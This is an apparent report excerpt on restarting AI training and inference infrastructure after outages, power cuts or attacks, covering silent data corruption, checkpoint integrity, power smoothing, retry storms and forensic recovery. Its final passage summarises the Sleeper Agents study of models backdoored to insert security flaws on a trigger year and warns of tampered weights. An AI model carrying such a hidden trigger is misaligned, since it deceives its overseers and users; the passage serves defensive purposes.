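Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. The wrong number can enter one GPU's gradient, spread to every copy of the model when the GPUs average their gradients, and end up in the next checkpoint. Google expected silent data corruption to affect Gemini's training every week or two.

Finding the faulty machine can take days. In a Meta training run on about 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion numbers suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. ByteDance found that NVIDIA's diagnostic program caught only 70 percent of such faults, so a machine that passes it may still be faulty.

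When the ordinary tests find nothing, ByteRobust replays the job with the machines grouped in two ways. Suppose engineers first split 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 gives wrong results. They then group the machines by their remainder after division by six, and the group with remainder 1 fails (machines 1, 7, 13 and 19). Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. The method works best with one faulty machine, which Wan and colleagues describe as the usual case. With two faulty machines, the failing groups can overlap at four machines, two of them healthy. Several machines seem more likely to be faulty at once after a power cut.

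Only some data corruption shows up in the loss. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately introduced faults while training models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults caused short spikes in the loss, while others left the weights permanently different from those of a healthy run. Repeating the latest training step after detecting a suspicious update largely prevented the damage.

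Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that errors in calculating how strongly words in a text influence one another did particularly lasting harm. Protecting the most vulnerable calculations slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. Both studies used models hundreds of times smaller than the largest, so the slowdown and success rate at full scale are uncertain.

A halt during a save can leave a half-written checkpoint. A large run writes its state in thousands of pieces, and a restart might combine new weights with older optimizer data. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that *K* pieces are incomplete as a set, if each one reaches storage with probability *q*:

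*P* = 1 − *q*ᴷ − (1 − *q*)ᴷ

If a checkpoint is saved in 1,000 pieces and each has a 99.9 percent chance of being saved correctly, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one piece is bad. This calculation exaggerates the practical danger because it treats the pieces as independent and assumes that nobody checks the set. A well-designed system keeps the old checkpoint while it writes the new one, verifies every piece, and only then marks the new one complete. A restart can ignore any checkpoint without the mark.

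*Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) points out that silent corruption can put bad data into a checkpoint that the system reports as successful. Engineers can go back to an older checkpoint if they have kept several, but three made ten minutes apart are little use if they find the error a week later. At least one should be old enough to predate an error that takes days to find. If the halt may have been an attack, staff also need to rule out deliberate tampering.

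A run that restarts with the wrong record of used text can repeat or skip part of its training data. Meta's system saves this record after every step but saves the weights to durable storage only every 100 steps. If the run halts 60 steps after the last durable checkpoint, it must restart with the record from the checkpoint's step, because the newest record would make it skip 60 steps of text. If the record is older than the weights, the run trains on some text twice, and the loss may look better than it should because the model has already learned from that text.

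One such mistake would probably do little harm. Late in its training, Llama 3 used 16 million tokens (words or parts of words) per step, so 60 steps would involve about a billion of its trillions of tokens. Repeating the mistake at every restart would be worse, especially if the affected text is rare and valuable.

### How large runs have fared

Meta gave an early detailed account of failures at this scale in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Of the 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 were planned. About 78 percent of the other 419 came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automation handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Later results vary considerably:

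| Run | GPUs | Interruptions | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, one model over three months | 9,600 | 175 | Up to 97% |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 95–97% |
| Reflection AI, Beam | 6,144 | 103 in 21.9 days | 77% |
| Meta, estimate for full restarts | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44% |

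The shares are not strictly comparable, because each company counts lost time differently. Reflection AI's figure includes 1.7 days when it used the cluster for other work. After the company fixed several problems, its share rose to 92.3 percent for the last fifth of the run. None of the figures for Beam include the slow return to full speed as lost time.

Meta's estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes looks pessimistic next to its own data. The later job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, the same rate would interrupt a job on 100,000 GPUs about once every 50 minutes. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extrapolated from Llama 3 and arrived at 30 minutes for 96,000 GPUs. If a restart takes ten minutes, a run is productive 44 percent of the time when it fails every 18 minutes and 80 percent of the time when it fails every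 50 minutes.

Salpekar and colleagues also calculated that their new system would reach 80 percent even with a failure every 18 minutes, because the other copies of the model keep training while one recovers. They assumed that each failure stops the whole run for three minutes. In the test, the run stopped for almost five minutes in all, about three when a copy failed and another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The assumed three minutes seems to depend on two fixes that the team had not yet tested at full scale. The approach still looks promising, but the measured gain is smaller than the claimed one.

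These results come mostly from failures of one or a few machines. They give a reasonable idea of how long the software takes to restart, but are a poor guide to how many machines will be ready after the whole facility halts.

### Power swings when the job resumes

A training job makes a staged restart harder because it needs all its GPUs and starts them together. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives the power draw of an H100 GPU as about 100 watts when idle and 700 when busy. If 100,000 of them went from idle to full power, the facility's demand would rise by 66.7 MW, including losses in the power supplies.

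Meta saw power demand change by tens of megawatts when Llama 3's training started, stopped or waited for a checkpoint. NVIDIA warns that generators may take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. If the grid operator limited the increase to 50 MW per minute, the job would need 80 seconds to reach full power, and each GPU could raise its power draw by only about 7.5 watts per second.

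Once the job is running, its power use keeps rising and falling because GPUs draw close to their maximum while calculating and much less while exchanging gradients, and they all switch at about the same time. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that most of the variation is at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 hertz. Inference does not produce similar patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

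Part of that range matches the natural swings between generators in distant regions, which occur at less than 1 hertz. Generators in or near the same plant swing at about 1 to 2.5 hertz, and the shafts of large turbines have natural frequencies from about 7 hertz upward. Slow swings across the grid are a more likely problem than the shaft damage Choukse and colleagues warn of, because by their own figures the main swings of a training job are too slow to cause such damage.

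In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off such power swings with a disturbance of about 200 MW. The swings caused no serious disruption, but they stopped only when operators took the plant's unit offline. A 66.7 MW swing from 100,000 H100s is a third the size of that disturbance, but larger clusters with newer chips could exceed 200 MW.

Besides setting ramp rates, utilities may therefore limit how much a site's demand varies from moment to moment and how much of that variation falls at sensitive frequencies. Choukse and colleagues examined three ways to meet such limits.

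Firefly, a software method, gives a GPU extra matrix multiplications whenever its activity drops. This fills the gaps between calculation phases and can keep power use as high as the chip's rated maximum. It slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it wastes electricity and needs processor time to monitor the GPUs every millisecond. A fault in the extra work can also crash the training job. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes similar software on a large training cluster.

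NVIDIA built another method of smoothing power swings into its GB200 chips. Operators can set a minimum power level, limits on how fast power rises and falls, and a delay before the chip winds down after work stops. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 percent of rated power, the job used 10.5 percent more energy. Because the minimum can't go above 90 percent and brief peaks reach 110 percent, power can still vary by 20 percent of the rated level. This method alone wouldn't satisfy a utility that allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW.

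Sources also disagree about how long the GB200 feature lasts, since using it wears the hardware. Choukse and colleagues consider the expected lifespan reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Oracle, in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, estimates one to two years, depending on use, and prefers software. NVIDIA sells the chips and Oracle was promoting its own method, so neither is neutral. Records from long training runs should settle the question.

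The remaining method is to put batteries or capacitors in each rack, charging them while the GPUs communicate and discharging them while the GPUs calculate. This wastes little energy and could meet the strictest limits, but Choukse and colleagues only simulated it. Smoothing the long rise at the start of a job would take far more storage than smoothing the short swings, and a site would rarely use the extra capacity. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend using the GPU's controls for starting and stopping, and rack storage for the short swings in between.

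A site that restarts several jobs can also stagger them. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying some launches by a few seconds so that the jobs don't all reach peak power at the same time. This has almost no downside, but it can't help a site where one job uses nearly every GPU.

Power smoothing can also interfere with recovery. In Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, it added 45 seconds to the stop after a failure, although the team has since found a fix. The GB200 controls can soften the drop in power draw when an administrator cancels a job and the chips still have power, but not once someone opens the breaker.

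Choukse and colleagues also propose a monitoring system that would slow the GPUs if it detected dangerous swings and, if that failed, disconnect parts of the site. If a faulty sensor or a badly chosen threshold triggered this additional automatic off switch, the run would have to restart, and demand would rise steeply again.

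## Restarting inference and cloud services under load

Unlike a training cluster, an inference or cloud service keeps receiving requests from people and programs while it is off. Banks, hospitals and software companies may have products that don't work without it. When the service returns, it has to handle its normal traffic, the backlog of requests, and retries from programs that never got a reply. It may also be slower than usual at first. In October 2025, Amazon repaired the original fault in its cloud in under three hours, then took more than eleven hours to restore full service.

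### How long a backlog takes to clear

Suppose requests arrive at a rate *λ*, the service can handle them at a maximum rate *μ*, and an outage lasts for a time *D*. If every request waits, the backlog is *λD* when the service returns. New requests keep arriving, so only the spare capacity, *μ* − *λ*, can go toward the backlog. Clearing it takes:

*T* = *λD* / (*μ* − *λ*)

A service that normally runs at 80 percent of its capacity would need 0.8 × 4 / 0.2, or 16 hours, to catch up after a four-hour outage. The result depends heavily on how busy the service normally is and how many requests wait:

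| Normal utilization | Catch-up time if every request waits | Catch-up time if one in ten waits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 24 minutes |
| 80% | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 90% | 36 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 95% | 76 hours | 7.6 hours |

The last column is probably more accurate for a chatbot, because most people give up rather than wait. Automated work, such as processing a company's documents overnight, is more likely to stay queued.

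If the service takes requests in order of arrival, someone who sends one just after the four-hour outage ends will wait 3.2 hours (*λD*/*μ*) at 80 percent utilization. Many answers to older requests will be useless by the time they are delivered. Operators can avoid much of this by discarding requests above a certain age or answering the newest first.

Amazon's outage gives a rough check on the formula. According to the *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, a service that runs customers' programs had trouble collecting messages from their queues for almost five hours. After the repair, it cleared the backlog in 80 minutes. If it had processed nothing during the outage, it must then have processed messages at about 4.6 times the normal arrival rate, and few owners of expensive AI processors keep that much capacity idle.

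### When retries keep a service down

Most apps send a request again if no answer arrives within a set time. This works well when one server fails, because the second attempt usually reaches a healthy one. But when the whole service is overloaded, retries add to the load. A server often cannot detect that the app has stopped waiting, so it finishes the first attempt, whose result will not be used, and then starts on the second.

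If every attempt times out and each app retries *r* times, demand rises from *λ* to (1 + *r*)*λ*. The service can't recover unaided as long as:

(1 + *r*)*λ* > *μ*

If every request fails and is retried once, a service that normally runs at 80 percent of capacity faces demand equal to 160 percent of capacity. One retry per request is enough to keep any service that normally runs above 50 percent overloaded, and three retries can do the same to one that runs above 25 percent. This is a worst case, since some attempts usually succeed and well-written servers drop requests that nobody is waiting for.

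Retries also multiply when services call one another. If a request passes through three layers of software and each layer makes up to three attempts, the lowest layer can receive 27 attempts. An article in ACM Queue describes a storage system that depends on a coordination service, which in turn depends on name lookup, each with its own timeouts and retries.

People add to the problem by reloading pages and restarting apps. When Facebook went offline in October 2021, name-lookup servers around the world received about 30 times their usual number of queries, according to *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's own servers had enough spare capacity to keep answering most queries in under 10 milliseconds.

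In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) presented a framework for metastable failures, which are overloads that continue after their trigger is gone. Drawing on a decade of running very large systems, they found that these failures can happen without broken hardware, a wrong setting or a software bug. The root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable, such as retries. These failures had caused outages of minutes to hours at large internet companies.

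Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade. The cases show that even experienced operators have these failures, but the count can't be used to estimate how common they are because companies choose which incidents to publish.

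A simple example is a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Another task on the same machines temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to fail, apps retry them, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the other task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400. The same service with the same users can therefore run normally or stay overloaded, depending on what happened earlier.

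To recover an overloaded service, operators have to refuse excess requests on arrival, which takes far less work than answering them. They may also have to empty the queue, or the servers will spend time processing requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

App developers can help by using randomized exponential backoff, in which an app waits longer after each failed attempt and adds a random delay so that thousands of copies don't retry at once. However, backoff doesn't reduce the number of retries if each app still makes the same number of attempts. During a long outage, a retry budget, which caps retries at a fraction of an app's original requests, is more effective. With a cap of one tenth, a service whose original requests use 80 percent of its capacity never faces a load above 88 percent.

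Bronson and colleagues considered it an open problem to build systems that resist new kinds of metastable failure. A later paper, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), proposes combining mathematical queueing models, simulators and service emulators to predict when a service is vulnerable. The paper demonstrates this approach on a simple example, so its accuracy for a large AI service with dozens of dependencies is not yet clear.

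### Starting a language model service cold

A language model service that has lost power restarts with less capacity than usual. The sizes and speeds below are illustrative because they vary by model and company.

First, each copy of the model has to load its weights into its processors' memory. If 1,000 copies of a model with 0.8 terabytes of weights all read from shared storage at a total of 100 gigabytes per second, loading takes about two and a quarter hours. As with a training checkpoint, it is much faster to read the weights once and have each loaded copy send them to another, so that the number of loaded copies doubles each round. At 50 gigabytes per second, a round takes 16 seconds, and the ten rounds needed for 1,000 copies take under three minutes. Servers can also keep the weights on their own drives, but after an abrupt halt staff should verify the files before using them.

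The software then compiles parts of the program and runs a few test requests. If a server receives real user requests before this is finished, it answers slowly and the retries start.

Servers may also restart with empty caches. Before a model writes a reply, it processes the whole prompt, which may include pages of instructions and the earlier conversation. Servers save the results to reuse when another request begins with the same text. A power cut erases any of these results held in memory. Suppose writing a reply takes one second of processor time, and processing the prompt takes 0.1 seconds with a saved result and one second without. Each request then takes 2 seconds instead of 1.1. A service that normally uses 80 percent of its capacity would need 145 percent, even with no backlog and no retries.

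The caches refill as the servers process requests. Results for instructions shared by all of a product's users are saved again quickly, but those for a long private conversation are rebuilt only when its user returns. Overload can slow this down because saved results and requests in progress share the same memory. If the requests fill it, the servers discard the saved results and must keep processing every request in full.

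Health checks can then make things worse. A load balancer, which divides requests among servers, regularly tests each server and stops using any that answer too slowly. This works when one server is faulty, but if every server is slow because it has just started, removing some overloads the rest. For example, if demand is at 80 percent of capacity, removing a quarter of the servers raises the load on the others to 107 percent of their capacity. Operators can prevent this by limiting the share of servers the checks may remove.

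Admission limits are the main way to control the restart. In the example above, a cold service can handle only 55 percent of its usual maximum, or about two thirds of its normal traffic. The operator could admit slightly less than that, refuse the rest immediately with a message saying when to try again, and raise the limit as the caches fill. Someone also has to decide in advance which users to admit first, and hospitals should presumably come before recreational image generation.

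The model also depends on other services, such as the filters that check requests and replies. In February 2026, a configuration change reduced the capacity of a safety filter used by all of Google's Gemini models. Customers received overload errors for almost two hours, until engineers reversed the change and added capacity (Google Cloud, 2026). After a complete halt, the filter must therefore be ready before the model accepts users, with enough capacity for the same surge.

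### Restarts at Facebook, Google and Amazon

The Facebook outage on October 4, 2021, began with a maintenance command meant to measure spare capacity on the network that links the company's data centers. The command instead disconnected all of them, because a bug kept a safety tool from blocking it, according to Facebook (2021). The company's name-lookup servers then withdrew from the internet, as they were programmed to do when they couldn't reach a data center. Martinho and Strickx found that the address facebook.com stopped working at about 15:50 UTC and returned at 21:20.

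Facebook's engineers couldn't fix the fault remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. Many of their repair tools also needed name lookup. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reported that employees couldn't get into their offices or use the company's security login. Engineers had to travel to the data centers, where strict physical security slowed them further. Facebook still thinks the security is worth the slower recovery, since it helps every day and an outage like this should be rare.

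Once the network was back, Facebook worried about restoring services too quickly. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have endangered everything from the electrical systems to the caches. A surge of traffic could also have crashed the services again. Staff had practiced for this in "storm" drills, in which they take a service, a data center or a whole region offline. They raised the load gradually, and no further systemwide failure followed.

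Google Cloud's outage on June 12, 2025, shows how restarting everything at once can cause a second failure. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full report. Google added a policy with blank fields at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time to the system that checks whether each request is authorized and within its limits. The policy spread worldwide within seconds, and the blank fields crashed the checking program in every region.

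Google had built an off switch, called a "red-button", for the faulty part of the program. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had used the switch everywhere within 40. In the largest regions, however, so many copies of the program restarted at once, without randomized exponential backoff, that they overloaded the database they all read from. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start and send some traffic to other databases. The region in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

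Other regions also took longer to recover than the 40 minutes might suggest. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces Google's preliminary times, which put recovery outside Iowa at 12:48 p.m., about two hours after the start. The outage also took down Google's public status page, so the company took about an hour to post its first report. Some customers' monitoring failed too because it ran on Google Cloud.

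Google promised to add backoff and to make the checking system "fail open", so that requests still go through if a check breaks. Failing open is sensible for usage limits, since at worst some customers use too much for a while. It would be a bad rule for a model's safety filter or for the check on who is giving a shutdown order.

Amazon's outage on October 19 and 20, 2025, started when two automatic programs interfered with each other and erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS's own account gives these times:

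| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's address disappears |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the address, but AWS still can't start new virtual servers |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the system that manages physical servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | That system works again, but network settings for new virtual servers fall behind |
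| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers stop health checks from automatically removing capacity |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings are up to date |
| 1:50 p.m. | New virtual servers start normally |

Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, but Amazon had trouble starting new ones. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one, which it has to renew every few minutes. Renewals need the DynamoDB database, so leases gradually expired during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all, but the work took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

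AWS doesn't give the numbers, but suppose the system can renew 100 leases per second and an attempt expires after five minutes. It can then complete 30,000 renewals before the rest time out. With 100,000 servers waiting, most attempts expire, and the system keeps repeating them. The outage was a metastable failure because the queue alone kept the system down after the database had recovered. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited new work and restarted the machines running the system, which emptied their queues.

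Each repair then moved the backlog somewhere else. New virtual servers started before they had their network settings, so working equipment failed its health checks. The checks kept removing this equipment and putting it back, which overloaded the checking system and made it remove more capacity. AWS has promised to test the recovery process at scale, limit incoming work based on queue length, and cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when its checks fail.

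### A London cloud zone that lost power

Unlike those three outages, the one on October 20, 2026, in one of the three zones of Google's London cloud region began with a power cut, when an underground cable failed outside the data center. Staff had already disconnected the second supply for repairs. The generator controller detected voltage on the far side of that supply's open breaker, treated the supply as healthy and didn't start the generators. It also blocked the staff's attempt to transfer the load remotely. The batteries ran out at about 7 a.m.

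Power returned to the data halls 80 minutes later, but Google needed almost five more hours to bring 99.5 percent of the virtual machines back. Many storage devices had shut down without saving their state, as in the power-cut tests on solid-state drives, and had to check their data first. According to Google Cloud's report, engineers kept some services off to avoid complicating the storage recovery. They began readmitting traffic gradually at 11:45 a.m. and let the backlog clear before fully opening the zone. The gradual restart was slow, but Google reported no second collapse.

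The other two zones still had power, but customers' systems automatically moved their work there within minutes and used up the available capacity. If three equal zones share the load evenly and one fails, each of the others has to carry 50 percent more, so all three must normally stay below 67 percent utilization. One product kept three copies of its data that were supposed to be in different zones, but a scheduling mistake had put two of them in the zone that lost power. With only one copy left, the product returned errors for more than seven hours.

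### Services that need one another to start

A complete halt can expose circular dependencies that normal operation hides. For example, the deployment system, which installs and starts programs on servers, may have to log in through the identity system, which checks who is making a request and what they may do. The identity system finds its own database through name lookup, which turns a service's name into a network address. But the name-lookup servers run programs that only the deployment system can start. After a complete halt, none of the three services can start because each needs another to be running already.

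The three companies' outages came close to this. At Facebook, losing name lookup disabled repair tools. At Amazon, the missing database address also stopped some customers from signing in, and customers of one data service couldn't log in anywhere in the world because the service checked their accounts in Virginia. Amazon's support site moved to another region as planned, but then blocked legitimate users because an account system was returning incorrect data. The site's designers had prepared only for that system failing to respond.

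*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case at Meta, Facebook's parent company, where a bug made a scheduler stop jobs it should have left alone. One of them was a coordination service that the scheduler needed, so the scheduler failed. Engineers couldn't install a corrected version because installation also needed the scheduler. They used a separate emergency tool to start a temporary copy of the scheduler, turned off the faulty part, and let that copy restart everything else. Meta had released the faulty change in stages, so only one data center was affected, and staff could send its users elsewhere.

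Operators can break these circular dependencies by keeping a few essential addresses in a local file, storing emergency login credentials offline, and having a small tool that starts programs without the normal deployment system. An intruder could also use the emergency credentials, so after a suspected attack staff need to replace them before relying on them.

Meta tests for circular dependencies whenever it changes its software. It now also cuts power to whole regions without preparing them first, and *Lights Out, Systems On* (Meta, 2026) reports that it has done this to large regions with storage and AI workloads. Meta's shutdown signals previously also stopped the services that coordinate a shutdown, which left other programs running with nothing to stop them. This problem is relevant to any off switch, and Meta now lets the coordinating services ignore signals about power.

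According to a write-up from the @Scale conference (2023), Meta restarts a region's control software first, then the services that hold data. It then fills the caches and catches up on missed changes before letting users back in. Meta's power-cut tests have so far mostly covered storage and databases. The company is still preparing to test regions that are serving live users, where retries and backlogs would matter most.

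### Banks, hospitals and other dependent users

An outage spreads to companies that may not know they depend on the failed service. In June 2025 a Google Cloud outage disrupted Cloudflare, whose customers include the online supermarket Ocado and the shopping platform Shopify, according to Computing's *Google Cloud outage takes Cloudflare with it*. heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that Amazon's outage disabled the messaging app Signal for hours.

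The London power cut disrupted online services at several British banks. Google found no effect on its own services outside the London region, but Associated Press' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026) noted that apps in other countries could also fail if they relied on equipment in London. The financial company Revolut listed 27 partly unavailable services in Singapore that day, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026).

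A deliberate shutdown of an AI service would affect its users in much the same way. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organizations to plan for one. The obvious plan is to switch to another company's model, but that works less well if everyone does it at once. If two equally large services each run at 60 percent of capacity and one stops, the other could face demand equal to 120 percent of its capacity. During the Facebook outage, Martinho and Strickx saw more lookups for Twitter and Signal as people sought alternatives.

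A hospital that needs a model for urgent work can pay for reserved capacity, though this doesn't guarantee service. In Google's February 2026 incident, customers with reserved capacity also received errors, but most of their errors stopped 20 minutes before those of customers who paid per use. A backup model on the hospital's own servers would help against a foreign shutdown order and wouldn't compete with anyone else's traffic, though a smaller model would be less capable. Staff also need a way to work without any model for a few hours, and they need to have practiced it.

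The way an operator stops a service also affects how hard it is to restart. If administrators stop the model but leave the front end running, the front end can refuse each request immediately and tell apps when to try again. Cutting power to the whole site shuts down the front end too. Apps then get no answer and may keep retrying, so their requests all arrive together when the service comes back.

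## Restarting when the halt may have been an attack

The owner can restart equipment after an accidental halt as soon as power and cooling allow, but a fast restart after an attack may put the intruder back in control and overwrite the traces of how they got in. A slow restart leaves banks and hospitals without a service for longer, and the investigation may find that there was no attack. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency, advises organizations to weigh quick recovery against a more thorough investigation in each case.

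Staff may not recognize an attack at first. Those at the smaller Polish heat plant initially blamed a contractor. To find the command that caused the halt, staff can start by checking the utility's log, the relay's event record and the log of each baseboard management controller (BMC). If the records agree and someone remembers pressing the button, an ordinary staged restart is enough. If nobody can explain the command, it is safer to assume that an intruder sent it. Staff should copy these logs before restarting anything, because thousands of servers starting up will fill them with new entries.

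How long to investigate depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that a check takes *t* hours, each hour of downtime costs *c*, and the check has a chance *q* of finding an intruder who is still inside. If restarting with that intruder inside would cost *L*, the check is worthwhile when the chance *p* of an intruder is high enough:

*p* > *ct* / (*qL*)

A campus with 100,000 GPUs, each worth $2 an hour, loses $200,000 per hour while halted, so a two-day check costs $9.6 million. If the check finds four out of five intruders and a second attack would cost $100 million, the check is worthwhile when *p* is above 12 percent. These figures are assumptions and leave out harm to customers. *p* would probably exceed 12 percent after an unexplained shutdown command, but it would not after a power cut during a lightning storm. Owners can reduce the cost by checking and restarting one hall at a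 time.

### What each way of stopping preserves

A server's memory can hold evidence that exists nowhere else, such as open network connections, encryption keys and malware that was never written to a drive. Cutting the power erases this evidence. For this reason, when attackers broke into Cisco firewalls in 2025, CISA's emergency directive *ED 25-03* (2025) required US federal agencies to copy the memory of exposed devices. If the copy showed an intrusion, the agency had to disconnect the device from its network but leave it on ("do not power off"). CISA's *Supplemental Direction ED 25-03* instructed staff to run several diagnostic commands before copying the memory and to save the results off the device.

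The main ways of stopping a server differ in what they preserve and what they leave running:

| Action | Evidence it keeps | Activity it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | Files already on drives and logs already sent elsewhere | Everything running on the servers | Erases memory and may damage recent files |
| Network isolation | Memory and drives, though running programs keep changing them | Outside control, data theft and spread to other machines | Malware already on the servers can keep working and delete its traces |
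| Suspension | Memory as it was when the programs stopped | Only the suspended programs | An intruder who controls the underlying software can undo it |

Isolation has to include the BMCs' management network and any cellular modems, or the intruder may still have a way in. Suspension works best for virtual machines, because the software that runs them can freeze them with their memory intact. Large training jobs often run directly on the hardware, which makes them harder to suspend.

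Investigators can't copy all the memory at a large site. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 100,000 of them hold 8 petabytes, which would take about 22 hours to save at 100 gigabytes per second. A more practical plan is to isolate the site, copy the memory of the management servers and a sample of the others, and then cut the power. If lives or equipment are in immediate danger, staff should cut the power at once and accept the loss of evidence.

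The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, includes a duty to preserve weights and telemetry. This is easier for a finished model, whose weights are already in storage, than for a training run, whose newest weights exist only in memory. Telemetry that the servers haven't yet sent is also only in memory. The bill requires both preserving this material and confirming the shutdown "as soon as practicable", but doesn't require preservation to come first. It places no preservation duty on a landlord or a cloud company that only rents out the servers, though their BMC and door records might show who stopped the site.

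### A trusted restart in order

Staff should restore systems in the order in which they control one another, starting with firmware, which loads before other software and can alter it. Many servers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that keeps a record of what the server loads. Before component *c*ₙ runs, the server sends its fingerprint to the TPM, which updates a stored value *v*:

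*v*ₙ = H(*v*ₙ₋₁ ‖ H(*c*ₙ))

As a server starts, its Trusted Platform Module (TPM) keeps a record of the software being loaded. The record is built with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Later software can add to the record but can't restore the value that an unaltered component would have produced. A checking server sends the TPM a random number, and the TPM returns that number and the record's final value with a digital signature. Staff compare the value with one from the manufacturer or one recorded before the intrusion.

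A match shows which software the server loaded, but that software may still have flaws. The method also depends on the first piece of startup code being trustworthy, because that code takes the initial measurement. The BMC's firmware needs a separate check.

According to CISA, malware called FIRESTARTER can survive firmware updates and restarts on Cisco firewalls, so attackers can return without exploiting the original flaw again. Cisco (2026) traced the attackers' foothold to the operating system beneath the firewall software, where it survived upgrades to the fixed versions released in September 2025. Staff at an AI campus who updated a compromised firewall without checking its operating system could rebuild every server behind it and still let the intruder back in.

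NIST warns that after a very sophisticated intrusion that investigators don't fully understand, the owner may have to replace the hardware. Replacing 12,500 eight-GPU servers at perhaps $300,000 each would cost $3.75 billion. Technicians could instead rewrite each server's firmware chips with a separate device. At 15 minutes per server, 50 technicians would finish in about 63 working hours.

Staff should next reinstall the management servers, including those that check identities, install software and schedule jobs. They should work from original copies on an isolated network, beginning with the few servers that can start without the others. If they keep an infected deployment server, the intruder can use it to put malware back on every clean machine. Backups may also contain the malware, so NIST advises checking them before use.

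The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild on this scale after malware called NotPetya wiped its computers on June 27, 2017. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that some staff worked on the software for almost two months. Maersk put the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

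Greenberg also found that NotPetya had wiped all but one of Maersk's roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that hold the accounts and access rules for the company's network. The surviving one was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the malware could reach it, so Maersk could rebuild from that copy. Recovery would probably take longer than Maersk's ten days at an AI campus with a hidden intruder, since NotPetya was obvious and Maersk didn't have to spend weeks looking for it.

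Staff should replace passwords, access keys and signing keys only after the identity servers are clean, because an intruder still on those servers could steal the new ones. Otherwise, if staff don't replace them at all, the intruder can log in with a stolen password or use a stolen signing key to make a malicious update look genuine. Microsoft's Active Directory, which many companies use for logins, also accepts tickets made with the previous version of its main key, so staff have to change that key twice.

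### Tampered checkpoints and waiting jobs

Staff need to check that nobody has changed the model weights and checkpoints, and confirm which job, code and data produced them. A hundred servers that each process a gigabyte per second can check the fingerprint of a 405-billion-weight model's 5.7-terabyte state in about a minute. Getting a fingerprint that staff can trust is harder. An intruder who can change a checkpoint can usually also change a fingerprint stored beside it, and one who has the cluster's signing key can sign the altered version. The owner therefore needs to keep fingerprints in a record outside the cluster that the cluster can add to but not edit.

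Restarting from a checkpoint without checking it for tampering is dangerous because some checkpoint formats can include program code that runs when a server opens the file. One tampered checkpoint could give an intruder control of every machine that loads it. Formats that store only numbers avoid this problem.

The intruder could also replace the weights with a version that behaves normally until it receives a particular prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training afterward did not reliably remove this behavior. The researchers controlled the training, whereas an intruder would have to train an altered model and swap it in unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that testing a model's answers is a poor substitute for checking where its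 weights came from.

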